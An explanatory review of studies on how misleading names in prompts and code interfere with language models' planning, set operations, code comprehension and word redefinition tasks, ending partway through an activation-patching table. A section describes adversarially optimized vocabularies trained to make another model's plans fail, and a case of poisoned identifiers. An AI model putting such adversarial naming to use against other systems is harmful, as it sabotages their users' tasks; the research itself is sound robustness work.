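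*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) renames these actions with either "deceptive" names, which are real words, or random strings of letters and digits. In the deceptive version, "attack" means pick up and "feast" means unstack. These words are mostly unrelated to the actions rather than opposed to them, so they are closer to neutral keywords than the label "deceptive" suggests.

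In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, with 20 sets of new names. For each action, the prompt listed which facts had to be true beforehand and which became true or false afterward. The table shows some of the results.

| Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Puzzles solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| The usual names | 96 |
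| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65 |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48 |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33 |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27 |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7 |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5 |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5 |

The set that starts with "release" gives each action a name with roughly the opposite meaning. To put block A on block C, a correct plan has to "release" A and then "separate" it from C. With nonsense words as the neutral version, the familiarity loss is 67 points (from 96 to 29) and the conflict loss is 22 (from 29 to 7). The last set in the table is misleading in a similar way, because "plant" means pick up and "harvest" means put down.

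Kharlapenko and colleagues propose that the usual meanings of names are hardest for models to ignore when the names share a theme, such as gardening or law. Cooking words are an exception, since models scored about the same with them as with nonsense words. Each theme had only one set of names, so the effect of the theme is hard to separate from the effect of the particular words.

Several other features of the study affect how to read these losses:

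- The researchers renamed the facts as well as the actions. In the "release" version, a block on the table is "floating", a block with nothing on top is "occupied", and an empty hand is "crowded". The conflict loss therefore covers the whole vocabulary, not just the commands.
- The prompt with the usual names explained the rules in ordinary sentences, without the lists of facts. Some of the familiarity loss may come from this change of format, and some from the model's having met Blocksworld in training.
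- Runs stopped at 24,576 tokens, and successful solutions with new names typically took 15,000 to 20,000. Some failures may be runs that reached the limit.

The conflict loss avoids the second problem because the nonsense and opposite names appeared in the same kind of prompt. It is reasonable evidence that misleading commands can do much more harm than unfamiliar ones, but only for one model, which is now old.

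### Names written to confuse a model

Obadinma and Zhu (2026) tested a larger range of models in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*. They described Blocksworld and two simple grid tasks in plain English, then renamed the actions, facts and objects in three ways. The random names were English words. For the tricky names, they asked Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to invent deceptive or confusing ones. For the optimized names, they trained the same model, rewarding it whenever its names made another model's plan fail. They tested about 50 vocabularies of each kind on five problems each, so the results depend much less on any one word. These are the percentages of correct Blocksworld plans when the models wrote the whole plan in one attempt.

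| Model | Usual names | Random words | Tricky names | Optimized names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 55 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 72 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91 | 28 | 48 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93 | 21 | 41 | 12 |

Three of the four models did better with tricky names than with random words. Across all three tasks, tricky names gave lower scores in five of the twelve comparisons, higher scores in six and the same score in one. The largest drop was DeepSeek-R1's, from 94 percent with random words to 57 percent with tricky names, on a task that involved walking to an object. The tricky names came from a small model that was asked for deceptive names. It did not necessarily produce opposites, and some of its names may have hinted at the original action.

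The optimized names had the lowest scores in all twelve comparisons, but the usual meanings of the words do not seem to be the cause. Names such as "toddlerfrostingfibonacci" and "magnificentratificationofsocks" do not suggest a conflicting way to move blocks. In one failed run, two blocks had long names that both began with "improvisational", so the model may have had trouble telling them apart.

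The models could often work out what the optimized names stood for. Obadinma and Zhu asked them to translate each vocabulary into sensible words, then gave them the task again in those words. o4-mini's success rate rose from 60 to 98 percent at walking to an object and from 40 to 64 percent on Blocksworld. It had therefore failed with the optimized names partly because it had to plan in an awkward vocabulary, even though it could recover much of the meaning when translating was its only task.

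### The choice of neutral name

QwQ-32B solved 65 percent of puzzles with random strings and 29 percent with nonsense words, though neither kind of name means anything. The conflict loss for the opposite names is therefore 58 points if the random strings are the neutral baseline and 22 if the nonsense words are. The random strings were easier because the model recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back, in about 2,000 tokens, so it hardly needed the supplied rules. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not see this with the other names.

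Nonsense words can also suggest a meaning. In *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of how AI agents discover tools, invented words such as "mifkand" led Claude Opus to make up a fantasy game around them. Random strings avoided this but were hard to handle reliably, and single letters worked best. The comparison covered 40 runs for each kind of name.

Unfamiliar names reduce the performance of newer models less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced every name with a random string in 360 planning tasks written in a formal language. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 solved tasks to 93, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 245 to 231. Gemini often recognized four of the eight kinds of task even with random strings, but on the other four its total still fell only from 141 to 134. The study did not test misleading names, so it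 does not show how much performance these models lose when a word's usual meaning conflicts with its meaning in the task.

### Misleading data under ordinary commands

Words can also interfere when the command keeps its usual meaning and only the data are misleading. *SetLexSem Challenge* (Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen, 2024) tests this with operations on sets of words. Union combines two sets, intersection keeps the members they share, and difference keeps the members of the first set not in the second. Symmetric difference keeps the members found in only one set.

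In one example, the sets {appearing, nan, grandpa, turnout} and {presence, gramps, appearance, granny} have no word in common, so their intersection is empty. But each contains two words for grandparents and two about appearing somewhere, because the researchers took two sets with separate themes and swapped half their members. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for swapped sets, unswapped sets and sets of random words.

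| Operation | One theme per set | Random words | Half of each set swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 91.6 | 80.1 | 88.6 |
| Intersection | 91.1 | 86.7 | 50.1 |
| Difference | 95.9 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| Symmetric difference | 88.8 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| All four | 91.8 | 81.1 | 71.9 |

These results come from Claude Haiku, an early small model, prompted to think step by step. Swapping lowered scores by about 9 points on average compared with random words, but the effect varied widely by operation. Scores fell 37 points on intersection, barely fell on difference, and rose on union. The drop may be largest for intersection because the model has to check whether a word appears in both sets, and "grandpa" and "gramps" are similar in meaning without being the same word. This explanation is a guess, because Akhbari and colleagues do not report which wrong members the model listed.

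In this test, "intersection" kept its usual meaning, and Haiku only had to treat the words as separate items. Clearer definitions of the commands would therefore do little to prevent this kind of error, and renaming the commands would leave the misleading data in place.

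## Misleading names in program code

An identifier is the name of a function, variable or other part of a program. Programmers choose most identifiers, and a name can suggest something different from what the code does. When a prompt includes such code, the name's usual meaning conflicts with the local definition the code gives it, even though no sentence in the prompt redefines a word.

### Why renaming leaves a program's behavior unchanged

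These two invented Python functions do exactly the same thing:

```
def average(scores):
    total = sum(scores)
    return total / len(scores)

def longest(words):
    first = sum(words)
    return first / len(words)
```

Both functions add up a list of numbers and divide by how many there are, so both return 4 for the list [2, 4, 6]. An identifier only connects the place where a program defines something to the places where it uses it, so changing every occurrence of a name in the same way doesn't change the program's behavior. The names `sum` and `len` are an exception here because Python defines them elsewhere. Renaming can also matter in the uncommon programs that look up their own names as text while running.

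Names are still useful evidence about ordinary code. Most functions called `average` do return an average, so a model that uses the name will usually predict the code better. A name also suggests what the programmer intended, which the code alone may not reveal. If a function called `average` returned the highest score, the name would help a reader notice the bug. But someone who asks what the function returns needs an answer based on the code.

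### Two Python functions swapped

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, ran an early test of this conflict on models that are now obsolete. Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions, such as `len`, which gives the length of something, and `print`, which displays it. One of their examples starts like this:

```
len, print = print, len
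def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The first line swaps the two names, so `print` now measures length and `len` displays values. The correct way to continue is `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` would display x and then try to measure the length of the result.

The researchers made 1,000 such items from functions in public GitHub repositories. For each item, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the function's original body, which the swap made wrong, and to a corrected body. Every model they tested this way gave the wrong body the higher probability on every item, so accuracy was zero. Model size could therefore affect only how strongly a model preferred the wrong body. In the table, a positive correlation means larger models preferred it more strongly.

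| Model family | Models | Parameters | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4 | 350 million to 175 billion | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT | 4 | 350 million to 175 billion | 0.94 |
| OPT | 6 | 125 million to 13 billion | 0.94 |
| CodeGen (several programming languages) | 4 | 350 million to 16 billion | 0.46 |
| CodeGen (further training on Python) | 4 | 350 million to 16 billion | 0.10 |
| FLAN-T5 | 5 | 80 million to 11 billion | 0.01 |
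| Codex | 2 | 12 and 175 billion | −1.00 |

GPT-3, InstructGPT and OPT showed inverse scaling. FLAN-T5 had no clear trend, and the performance of the CodeGen models, which were trained on more code, changed little with size. The Codex correlation is almost meaningless because it is based on only two points, and the correlation between two points that differ is always 1 or −1.

The researchers could not score chat models by probability, so they showed each model both programs, in both orders, and asked which was more likely to be correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4 percent of the time, and two early Claude models did so 10 to 18 percent of the time. Guessing would have been correct 50 percent of the time, so these models consistently favored the program that used the old meanings.

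The test has no neutral version, so it cannot measure conflict loss. The wrong answers were also real code from public repositories, which may have been in some models' pretraining data. That would make these answers more probable even without a conflict over the names. When the researchers swapped less common functions instead of built-in ones, the GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong answers, but less strongly.

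### The same code with four sets of names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral version in Face/Off, a test framework that shows a model the same code with different names. Besides the original names, it has three kinds of replacement:

- Similar names are close to the originals in meaning.
- Anonymous names are placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`.
- Confusing names come from an unrelated piece of code, the donor. The donor's function name replaces the original function name, its first variable name replaces the first variable name, and so on.

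The original, anonymous and confusing versions correspond to fitting, neutral and misleading keywords. The framework changes only names that the code itself defines, so all four versions behave identically. Donors are chosen at random, so a confusing name may occasionally fit its new place well.

One example in the study is a function that computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean.

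| Names | Function | First line of its body |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `mean_absolute_deviation(numbers)` | `mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)` |
| Anonymous | `func0(para0)` | `var0 = sum(para0) / len(para0)` |
| Confusing | `even_odd_count(num)` | `even_count = sum(num) / len(num)` |

GPT-3.5 completed the function correctly with the original and anonymous names. With the confusing names, it wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4], the right answer is 1, since the numbers are on average 1 away from their mean of 2.5. GPT-3.5's code returns 0, because the list has two even and two odd numbers. The code also overwrites the mean that the first line computed.

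Shen and colleagues used four main tasks. In matching, the model decides whether a description fits a piece of code. In search, it ranks pieces of code by how well they fit a description. In summarization, it describes a piece of code in one sentence. In completion, it finishes a partly written function, which the researchers then run. They removed the written problem descriptions from the completion task so that the model could not simply follow them.

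The next table shows the percentage of correct answers in matching and completion. The study is from 2026, but its models are several generations old.

| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | GPT-3.5 | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Matching | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Matching | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
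| Matching | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Completion | GPT-3.5 | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Completion | Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| Completion | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| Completion | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

In matching, replacing good names with anonymous ones lowered scores by 5 to 11 points, and replacing the anonymous names with confusing ones lowered them by another 10 to 17. In completion, anonymous names lowered scores by at most 4 points, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them. Confusing names then lowered scores by another 10 to 32 points. Confusing names therefore did more damage than the loss of good names, except for GPT-3.5 in matching, where the two losses were about equal.

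That exception depends on a doubtful figure, GPT-3.5's matching score with anonymous names. Two other tables in the paper list this score as about 71.5 percent, the same as the model's score with similar names. The 71.5 looks like a copying mistake, but if it is right, the conflict loss is 14 points and the familiarity loss is 7.

Half of the descriptions in the matching task were wrong and chosen at random, and the models nearly always rejected those. Their errors came mainly from rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-3.5 accepted 57 percent of the correct descriptions with the original names, 35 percent with anonymous names and 15 percent with confusing names. Some of these rejections are understandable, since a reader might also say that a function named for one task doesn't match a description of another.

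Completion has a different weakness. The start of a function often doesn't determine what the rest should do, especially when neither its name nor a description explains its purpose. Yet DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 89 percent of the anonymous functions correctly, so it had probably been trained on many of these problems, which come from HumanEval, a public set released in 2021. But that doesn't readily explain the conflict loss, because anonymous names also hide a function's purpose.

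Scores fell most in code search, where a model has to find the code that matches a description. A model scores 100 if the right code always ranks first, and a search counts half as much if the right code ranks second. CodeBERT, a small model for code, scored 93 with the original names, 73 with anonymous names and 37 with confusing ones. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 scored 91, 72 and 47. Both models turn the code and the description into lists of numbers and compare them, without reasoning about what the code does.

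The summarization results are the weakest evidence. The score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference description. Confusing names lowered it from 18–20 to 13–15 for the four larger models. But GPT-3.5 scored 15.0 both on intact code with anonymous names and on code with all its tokens in random order, so a model can evidently get much of this score by picking out words on the right topic.

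### Whether answers move towards the donor's meaning

If confusing names only disorient a model, it should make errors of all kinds, but if they mislead it, its answers should resemble what the donor code does. Shen and colleagues tested this by asking each model to choose between the correct description and a description of the donor code. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for each model.

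| Names | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Anonymous | 81.4 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Confusing | 52.4 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 76.1 |

Three of the models did essentially as well without meaningful names as with them, so they could work out the right description from the rest of the code. They still got 21 to 27 percent of the answers wrong when the code contained the donor's names. This is the study's best evidence of interference, because the familiarity loss has almost disappeared and the conflict loss remains. GPT-3.5's 52 percent is harder to interpret, because the model may have followed the donor's names about half the time or may have been guessing.

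With confusing names, the summaries also shared more words with the donor's description than with an unrelated one, though they were still closer to the correct description. The models seem to have mixed the two meanings more often than they replaced one with the other. Some overlap is expected, however, because a summary that merely repeats a function's name will share words with the donor's description.

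### Which names mattered most

In a separate summarization test, the researchers renamed one identifier at a time. The average score was 16.8 after they renamed the function, 18.5 after they renamed a parameter (an input to the function) and 19.0 after they renamed a variable inside the function. The function name appeared only 1.1 times on average, compared with 3.3 for a parameter and 2.5 for a variable, so frequency can't explain its greater effect. Function names usually describe the whole task, which is also what a summary should do. The result may not hold for tasks that depend on a detail inside the function. The paper does not state which model produced these scores.

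Hiding the names of library functions also lowered matching accuracy, by 2 to 4 points. To hide a name without breaking the program, the researchers added a line that gave the function a new name, then used the new name everywhere else. They compared this with code that had anonymous names and a similar but useless extra line. This control was necessary because adding a useless line to the original code lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 78 to 64 percent.

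### Warnings and further training

Shen and colleagues tried two changes to the summarization prompt. One added examples of renamed code with correct summaries. The other warned the model that names might have been altered and told it to replace them with placeholders before summarizing the code. Several scores with confusing names improved, while scores with the original names hardly changed, but no combination closed the gap between them. With confusing names, the best scores for GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 were still lower than when the researchers anonymized the names beforehand, possibly because the misleading names were still in the prompt and could affect the summary.

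The researchers also fine-tuned three smaller models to write summaries, using original code, anonymous code or an equal mixture. These are the summarization scores:

| Model | Training code | Original names | Anonymous names | Confusing names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| CodeBERT | Anonymous | 18.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| CodeBERT | Mixed | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
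| CodeT5 | Original | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| CodeT5 | Anonymous | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| CodeT5 | Mixed | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Anonymous | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Mixed | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Training on anonymous code raised scores with confusing names by 3 to 4 points and lowered scores with the original names by 1 to 2. The mixture kept most of the benefit of good names and helped with anonymous ones, but it raised scores with confusing names by less than a point. The mixture probably teaches a model to use real words and to read the code more closely when it sees placeholders. Confusing names are real words, so the model would still use them. None of the training code had confusing names, so the experiment does not show whether training on such code would work better.

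### When names mattered less

The main tasks reward a model for knowing what code is for, and a good name is legitimate evidence of that. Shen and colleagues therefore added a control task in which the code near a variable was enough to determine the answer. The model had to identify the variable's type, such as whether it holds a number, a piece of text or a list. If a line sets a variable to `[]`, for example, it holds a list whatever its name. The test covered 317 variables from 217 projects, with these percentages of correct answers:

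| Variable's name | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Anonymous | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Suggests another type | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

Replacing the original name never produced a statistically significant change in performance. GPT-4o-mini did significantly better with a misleading name than with an anonymous one. So a misleading name does not always interfere, and it may do little harm when a line or two of code makes the answer clear.

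The control also differed in that it changed only one variable name, while the main tasks changed every local name, including the function's. Part of the contrast may come from the number of misleading names rather than from how easy the answer was to find.

### A function with parameters called max and min

Misleading names also cause errors in code that nobody has altered for an experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that searches a model's replies, mostly to real user prompts, for unexpected behavior. The system then edits the prompt to find the cause. One user had asked for an explanation of an animation script of about 50 lines, which contained this JavaScript function:

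```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and `Math.floor` rounds down to a whole number. The table below shows the steps of the call `randomNum(10, 2)`.

| `Math.random()` | Times 10 | Rounded down | Plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 9 | 11 |

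With `max` set to 10 and `min` set to 2, the call returns numbers from 2 to 11, because the results start at `min` and stop just short of `max` + `min`. But Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google, stated that the call returns numbers from 2 to 9, as though `max` were a limit on the result. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when Karvonen and colleagues renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else.

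They also tried other pairs of names, again with 30 replies each:

| First parameter | Second parameter | Replies without the error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| `max` | `min` | 13 |
| `upper` | `lower` | 43 |
| `range` | `offset` | 80 |
| `a` | `min` | 83 |
| `multiplier` | `offset` | 90 |
| `max` | `offset` | 93 |
| `a` | `b` | 97 |

Changing either name removed most of the errors, so they came mainly from the combination of the two names. Together, `max` and `min` suggest the two ends of a range, and `upper` and `lower` do so less strongly. The smaller differences are uncertain, since 83 and 93 percent are only three replies apart. The percentages also slightly overstate how often the model understood the range correctly, because a reply that never mentioned the range counted as free of the error.

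The researchers then kept `max` and `min` and changed other parts of the prompt. Showing the function without the rest of the script made no real difference, with 7 percent of replies free of the error. Adding a comment that described `max` as a multiplier and `min` as an offset raised the figure only to 27 percent. The comment in effect defined the names in plain words beside the code, but Gemma usually still relied on their ordinary meanings. When asked to look for bugs, Gemma avoided the error in 57 percent of replies.

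According to the system's report, Gemma often worked through the arithmetic correctly and then contradicted it when summing up the range. Swapped operators probably cause a different failure, in which the model calculates with the old meanings and so has no correct steps to contradict. Another model wrote the report, and Karvonen and colleagues do not treat its explanations as established. The counts from the edited prompts are firmer evidence.

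A programmer who names two parameters `max` and `min` most likely meant the result to lie between them, so the function has a bug. A helpful reply would have described the actual range and pointed out that it doesn't match the names. Gemma described the intended function instead, which could leave the user unaware of the bug.

This case does not show how common such errors are, because the system searches for surprising behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of a model's replies, and the researchers picked this example to illustrate the method. They also ran Gemma without a separate reasoning stage, so a reasoning model might avoid the error.

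*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned deliberately scrambled code back into readable code. Wrong but plausible names in the scrambled version reappeared in the model's reconstruction. This is weaker evidence of interference than a wrong answer about what the code does, because a model could copy a wrong name and still understand the code, but the copied name can still mislead the next reader.

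### Programmers are misled by names too

Programmers also rely on names, with good reason, so these tests may hold models to a standard that people don't meet. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) asked 88 Java developers to find mistakes in short programs. The developers found logic errors about 14 percent faster when the programs used names like `convertUnderScoreToCamelCase` instead of shorter ones like `camelcase`. The longer names did not help with errors such as a missing bracket, which a reader can spot without understanding the program. Only the more experienced developers clearly benefited. In *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend* (2018), a similar experiment with 72 professional C# developers, participants were 19 percent faster with whole words than with single letters or abbreviations.

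In the psychology of programming, a "beacon" is a feature that typically indicates what a program does (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002). A familiar name can be a beacon. Shen and colleagues cite research in which misleading beacons gave programmers a false first impression of a program. They also cite evidence that experts build their understanding from the order in which a program's steps run, as well as from beacons.

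Misleading names in real code can also cause a conflict loss in human programmers. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson with six functions from real software libraries. Programmers saw each function with either its original variable names or `a`, `b`, `c` and so on. The researchers concluded that some original names were so misleading that meaningless letters would have been better, although the people who wrote the functions presumably hadn't meant to mislead anyone.

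So the effect has the same direction in people and language models, but its size may differ. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. Both groups had to predict the exact output of 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students and for the three models that scored highest with meaningless names.

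| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate students | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |

The conflict loss was 10 to 12 points for these models but less than 1 point for the students as a whole. Beginners lost almost 8 points when the names became meaningless, but hardly any more when they became misleading. The most experienced students did best with misleading names. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely more on the structure of the code. That result is uncertain because there were only 50 students, and splitting them by experience and their answers by code version leaves few answers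 in each group.

The models' scores average over many prompt styles, including some designed to distract them, so their overall accuracy can't be compared directly with the students'. The drop in accuracy from meaningless to misleading names is a fairer comparison, since each model saw all versions of the code under the same prompts. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected by misleading names.

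Programmers at work can also run the code, read its documentation or ask a colleague, which would correct many false first impressions. Face/Off gave the models none of these aids, and Shen and colleagues do not claim that people and models differ in kind. A coding agent that can run `randomNum(10, 2)` a few hundred times would soon see an 11, whatever it first assumed about `max`.

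## Measuring and locating the old meaning inside a model

Most of the experiments so far counted right and wrong answers. A count misses interference too weak to change the answer and doesn't show where in the model the old meaning has its effect. Researchers can measure weak interference by comparing the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, and they can locate the effect by changing the numbers inside the model while it runs.

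### A Stroop task for language models

*Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935) describes a now-classic psychology task in which people name the ink color of a printed word and take longer when the word names another color. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) introduces a similar test for local definitions.

In one item, the prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The target answer is "forest". Its rival is "hospital", which the model would ordinarily associate with doctors. In the neutral version, a weakly associated word such as "class" replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question, but the target and the rival stay the same. For each prompt, Wang calculated a margin, S, that measures how strongly the model prefers the target:

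```
S = log P(target) - log P(rival)
Interference = S(neutral prompt) - S(misleading prompt)
```

P is the probability the model gives to a word as the continuation of the prompt, and the logarithm is natural. When S is zero, the two words are equally likely. Each additional unit of S multiplies the ratio of the target's probability to the rival's by about 2.7. The interference score is therefore a conflict loss measured in log-probability instead of percentage points.

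These are the results for the "doctor" item with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct:

| Prompt | Margin | How much likelier "forest" is than "hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (average of six words) | 16.64 | About 17 million times |
| "Doctor" | 8.03 | About 3,100 times |

The interference is 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61, so using "doctor" cut the target's advantage by a factor of about 5,500. "Forest" was still far more likely than "hospital", so a test that only checked which word was more likely would have missed the interference.

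Much weaker interference can change the answer if the neutral margin is small. For example, if the neutral margin is 1 and the interference is 2, the margin with the misleading word is −1, and the rival answer is more likely. The score therefore does not measure the error rate, because whether the answer changes also depends on the neutral margin.

The margins may be so wide partly because models often repeat words from their prompts, and the prompt contains "forest" but not "hospital". The neutral prompt also contains "forest", so subtracting one margin from the other should remove most of this effect. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a related study of how later context can undo a definition, adds a caution that also applies here: a change in these probabilities may reflect which word the model tends to write, not how it interprets the redefined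 word.

### Which definitions and prompts cause more interference

Wang tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, all now several generations old. They were OLMo-1B and the base (pretrained only) and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Mistral 7B. Average interference was positive for every model, from 1.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 for the base Qwen2.5-7B. These averages mean that the familiar word cut the target's advantage by a factor of about 4 to 15.

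The 176 items covered four kinds of redefinition.

| Kind | Example | Rival | Items | Average interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | "small" means "big" | tiny | 80 | 1.16 |
| Technical terms | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 30 | 2.54 |
| Words and names with several meanings | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 30 | 2.66 |
| Arbitrary pairs | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 36 | 3.97 |

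Ordinary associations could explain this order. "Small" is closely associated with both "big" and "tiny", so the familiar word may help both the target and the rival. Similarly, "jaguar" is already the name of a car. Nothing about doctors suggests a forest, so in that item the familiar word helps only the rival. But the antonym prompts also asked for a synonym instead of a related word, which may account for part of the gap.

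Antonyms make up almost half of the items, so they strongly affect each model's average. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had the lowest average because its interference on antonyms was −0.63, the only negative result for any model on any kind of redefinition. Its interference on arbitrary pairs was 4.38, above the average for all models.

Wang also presented every definition in four ways.

| Framing | Wording of the definition | Average interference |
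|---|---|---|
| Game rule | In this game, doctor means forest | 3.15 |
| Glossary | A glossary for this document defines "doctor" as "forest" | 2.06 |
| One passage | For this passage only, interpret "doctor" as "forest" | 1.94 |
| Technical document | The term "doctor" refers to "forest" | 1.75 |

None of the framings removed the interference. Game rules caused the most, but this may be due to the prompt's format rather than the idea of a game. It was the only prompt laid out as a question and answer, with an instruction to reply in one word or phrase, while the other three ended in an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. The ranking also varied between models. Game rules caused the most interference in 7 of the 11 models, but for the base Gemma-2-9B they scored 1.68, compared with 3.23 for the technical document.

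### Strong associations predict more interference

To test whether strong associations are harder to override, Wang also asked each model for a word related to "doctor" without redefining anything. The strength of the usual association is how much more probable the rival is than the target under this prompt, measured as log P(rival) − log P(target).

Wang used a regression to estimate how interference changes with association strength when other factors are held constant, including word frequency, framing, kind of redefinition, model family, model size and instruction tuning. Each extra unit of association strength predicted 0.114 more units of interference. Separate estimates for each kind of redefinition were 0.202 for arbitrary pairs, 0.185 for technical terms, 0.150 for words with several meanings and 0.026 for antonyms, the last of which is not statistically different from zero.

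For an arbitrary pair, a usual association that is 5 units stronger (a ratio about 150 times as large) predicts about 1 unit more interference. If a model ignored the definition completely, the same difference would lower the margin by about 5 units. The much smaller effect suggests that the definitions cancelled most, but not all, of the usual association. This estimate is rough because it relies on correlations between items that also differ in other ways.

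People show a similar pattern in the Stroop task. A word slows color naming more when it is more relevant to the task (MacLeod, *The Stroop Effect*).

In the same regression, instruction tuning and larger size each predicted less interference. The averages for individual models are less consistent.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.31 | 2.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.71 | 1.72 |
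| Gemma-2-2B | 1.67 | 2.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.33 | 1.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.67 | 2.26 |

Instruction tuning was associated with less interference in the three larger models and more in the two smaller ones. In both Qwen and Gemma, the larger model had more interference than the smaller one before tuning and less after it. The benefit of tuning was mostly limited to antonyms. On arbitrary pairs, four of the five tuned models had more interference than their base versions. These results give little reason to expect a larger or better-tuned model to handle every kind of redefinition better.

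### How activation patching works

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the prompt. The next layer updates each token's activation using that activation and those of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the final token's activation determines the probabilities for the next word.

Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of a model into another to test what they do. Wang used it on antonyms, in four steps:

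1. Run the neutral prompt, which might define "label" as "big", and save the activations.
2. Run the misleading prompt, which defines "small" as "big", and record the margin between "big" and "tiny".
3. Run the misleading prompt again, but at one layer replace the activations of chosen words with the saved ones. The later layers then continue from the altered numbers.
4. Measure the new margin and calculate how much of the lost margin has returned.

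The recovery, R, is:

```
R = (M_patched - M_misleading) / (M_neutral - M_misleading)
```

M is the margin in each run. If the neutral margin is 10, the misleading margin is 6 and the patched margin is 9, then R is (9 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 0.75. A value of 1 means the patch restored the margin to its neutral value, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it reduced the margin further.

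Wang patched three words: the defined word, the target word in the definition, and the defined word where it appears again in the question. The defined word is "small" in one prompt and "label" in the other. The target word is "big" in both, but its activation differs because the layers have mixed in information from the words before it.

The next table shows the average recovery for the five models in this experiment. Wang chose the layer where patching all three words worked best.

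| Model | Layer | Defined word in both places | All three words | All three, but "big" from another item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 0.89 | 0.99 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 15 | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.69 | 1.05 | −0.54 |
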